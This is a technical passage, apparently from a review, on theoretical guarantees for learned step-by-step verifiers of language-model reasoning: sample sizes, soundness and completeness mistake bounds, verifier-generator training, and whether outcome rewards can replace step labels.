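A verifier with error above ε agrees with all n labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, and a union bound over the M verifiers gives the result. For the 80-bit adapters described earlier, ln M is about 55. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, about 5,800 solutions are enough, whatever their length. But some 80-bit adapter would have to judge every step perfectly, which is doubtful because adapters this small had error rates of 13% or more on safety benchmarks.

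For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues use the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of verdicts. The required number of solutions is then of order

(1/ε) ( VC(H) ln T + ln(1/δ) ),

where T is the maximum length. The length enters only through its logarithm because n solutions contain at most nT steps, and the number of verdict patterns on those steps grows like a power of nT. Going from 10 steps to 100 doubles the main term, whereas dividing the permitted step error by T would increase the requirement tenfold.

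This guarantee still depends on the distribution of solutions. If the verifier flags step 6 as wrong, a language model can rewrite that step and try again until the verifier accepts the solution. The final solution has then gone through many rounds of selection, and its rewritten steps may be unlike any in the training sample.

### Verifiers that never accept a faulty solution

Balcan and colleagues require a stronger property to cover such use. The problems still come from a fixed distribution, but on most of them the verifier must reject every faulty solution, regardless of who wrote it or how many attempts came before.

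This is possible with few examples if each problem has at most k correct solutions and the learner sees all of them for every training problem. Balcan and colleagues call the source of these solutions a gold-standard reasoner, and they assume a finite set Σ of possible steps. The correct solutions form a tree, and every step that leaves the tree gives a negative example. With the same number of training problems as before, (1/ε)(ln M + ln(1/δ)), the learned verifier accepts exactly the correct solutions on at least a 1 − ε fraction of new problems. For a class with finite VC dimension, ln(kT|Σ|) replaces ln T.

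If a step is any string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, Σ has 10^100 members. Its logarithm is only 230, but no computer could list the negative examples. The verifier would also reject valid solutions that the gold-standard reasoner did not produce, including harmless rewordings. When there is one correct solution and Σ is small, one can use such a verifier to solve the problem by trying every possible step until it accepts one, so learning the verifier is as hard as learning to write the solution.

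Most mathematical problems have too many correct solutions to list. If the learner is given one random correct solution per problem, it can keep every verifier in the class that accepts all of these solutions, and accept a new solution only if every remaining verifier does. The perfect verifier always remains, so this rule never accepts a faulty solution. If the sample is large enough, the rule also accepts at least a fraction 1 − η of the correct solutions on most problems. The table gives sufficient sample sizes for M = 1,000, ε = η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

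| Goal | Training data | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first faulty step in new solutions from the same distribution | One labelled solution per example | About 100 |
| Accept exactly the listed correct solutions on 90% of problems | All correct solutions to each problem | About 100 |
| Never accept a faulty solution, and accept 90% of correct ones on 90% of problems | One random correct solution per problem | About 70,000 |

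The last figure comes from (M ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε), which grows linearly with M instead of with ln M. Balcan and colleagues prove that some classes require a number of examples proportional to M. In their construction, the possible solutions to one problem fall into M groups, only one of which is faulty. Each verifier in the class rejects exactly one group. A correct example shows only that its own group is not the faulty one. A learner that has seen at most M/4 examples must therefore accept many unseen groups to approve even half of the correct solutions. With probability at least one third, the faulty group is among those it accepts.

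Some large classes avoid this limit. Suppose there are n possible axioms and each verifier permits some subset of them, which gives 2^n verifiers. The learner can accept only solutions whose axioms have all appeared in correct solutions it has already seen, and the required sample grows with n instead of 2^n. Neural networks lack this structure. If the class can fit any labels, for every new solution some network agrees with all the training data but rejects that solution, so the rule would accept only the training solutions.

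### Training the verifier together with the generator

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) allows a few faulty acceptances and lets solutions arrive in any order, possibly in response to earlier verdicts. After each solution, the verifier learns where the first faulty step was. Accepting a faulty step is a *soundness mistake*, and rejecting a correct one is a *completeness mistake*. Realisability still holds, meaning that the class contains a perfect verifier.

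For a class of M verifiers, following the majority and discarding every verifier that was wrong leads to at most log₂ M mistakes in total, or 9 for M = 1,000. If soundness mistakes are forbidden, the worst case rises to M − 1, or 999. Allowing one soundness mistake reduces the worst-case total to at most 44, and allowing two reduces it to at most 18.

These limits lead to a guarantee for the verifier and language model together. Balcan and colleagues call a language model *α-good* on a problem if, after any correct partial solution it produces, its next step is correct with probability at least α. The system samples a next step repeatedly until the verifier accepts one. If too many attempts fail, it outputs "I don't know". With α = ½, a model working alone might complete one in 1,024 ten-step solutions correctly, but with a perfect verifier and up to 11 attempts per step, it would complete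 more than 99% correctly.

For a learned verifier, let M_s and M_c be the limits on soundness and completeness mistakes. Suppose the language model is α-good on a share g of problems. With probability at least 1 − δ over training, the system returns an incorrect solution on at most a share

ε_s = ε M_s/(M_s + M_c)

of new problems, and says "I don't know" on at most a share (1 − g) + ε + δ. Taking M_s = 1, M_c = 44 and ε = 0.05 gives at most 0.11% incorrect solutions. The training procedure uses about 7,200 problems for these values, and then a second sample to choose between the verifiers that training produced. With 10 steps and 11 attempts each, the first stage could require up to 800,000 expert judgements, as many labels as in PRM800K, though most problems would need far fewer than the maximum.

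This guarantee covers the shift that the verifier causes, because training includes solutions written in response to the verifier's mistakes. Balcan and colleagues prove that recordings of a language model working with a perfect verifier cannot always replace such training. In their example, the language model proposes a particular bad step only after the verifier has wrongly rejected a correct one. A perfect verifier never does that, so the bad step hardly ever appears in the recordings. With m recordings and a class of VC dimension d, the learned verifier must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept faulty ones at a rate of order d/m. Interactive training reduces the rate of faulty acceptances to order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. Fixed datasets of labelled steps have a similar gap, since their solutions were written before the reward model existed.

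The assumptions remain demanding. A language model is α-good only if every correct partial solution it produces can still lead to a full one, so the expert must reject steps that are valid but lead nowhere, which ordinary correctness labels do not do. The mistake limit, log₂ M, is also too large to be useful for a network with billions of weights, because it is in the billions too. For an 80-bit adapter the limit is only 80, but a majority vote over 2^80 verifiers is infeasible.

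### Whether step labels are necessary

All of these results assume that step labels are available. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether reinforcement learning needs them. The usual argument for step labels is that with only a reward for the whole solution, the learner must work out which steps led to it, and that data from one policy cover another policy's whole solutions poorly, for the same reason that importance weights grow with length.

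Jia and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards. Their proof relies mainly on a lemma that relates distribution shift over whole solutions to shift at individual steps. They conclude that step labels probably do better in experiments because of the algorithms used, rather than because outcomes fundamentally lack information.

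They also show that, given a verifier or the ability to sample continuations, the *advantage function* of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model. The advantage of a step is the expected final reward after the step minus the expected final reward before it. If continuations succeed 40% of the time before a step and 70% after it, its advantage is 0.3. The soft labels in Math-Shepherd estimate these success rates, so the difference between two consecutive labels estimates an advantage.

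The theorem concerns how much data it takes to train a good policy, so step labels can still be needed for other purposes. Training on outcomes does not penalise an invalid step that still leads to the right answer, like the one in the logic example at the start. An advantage can also be negative for a valid step that makes success less likely, or positive for an invalid step that leads to the right answer. A developer who wants to certify that the steps are correct therefore still needs labels for whether each step is correct.
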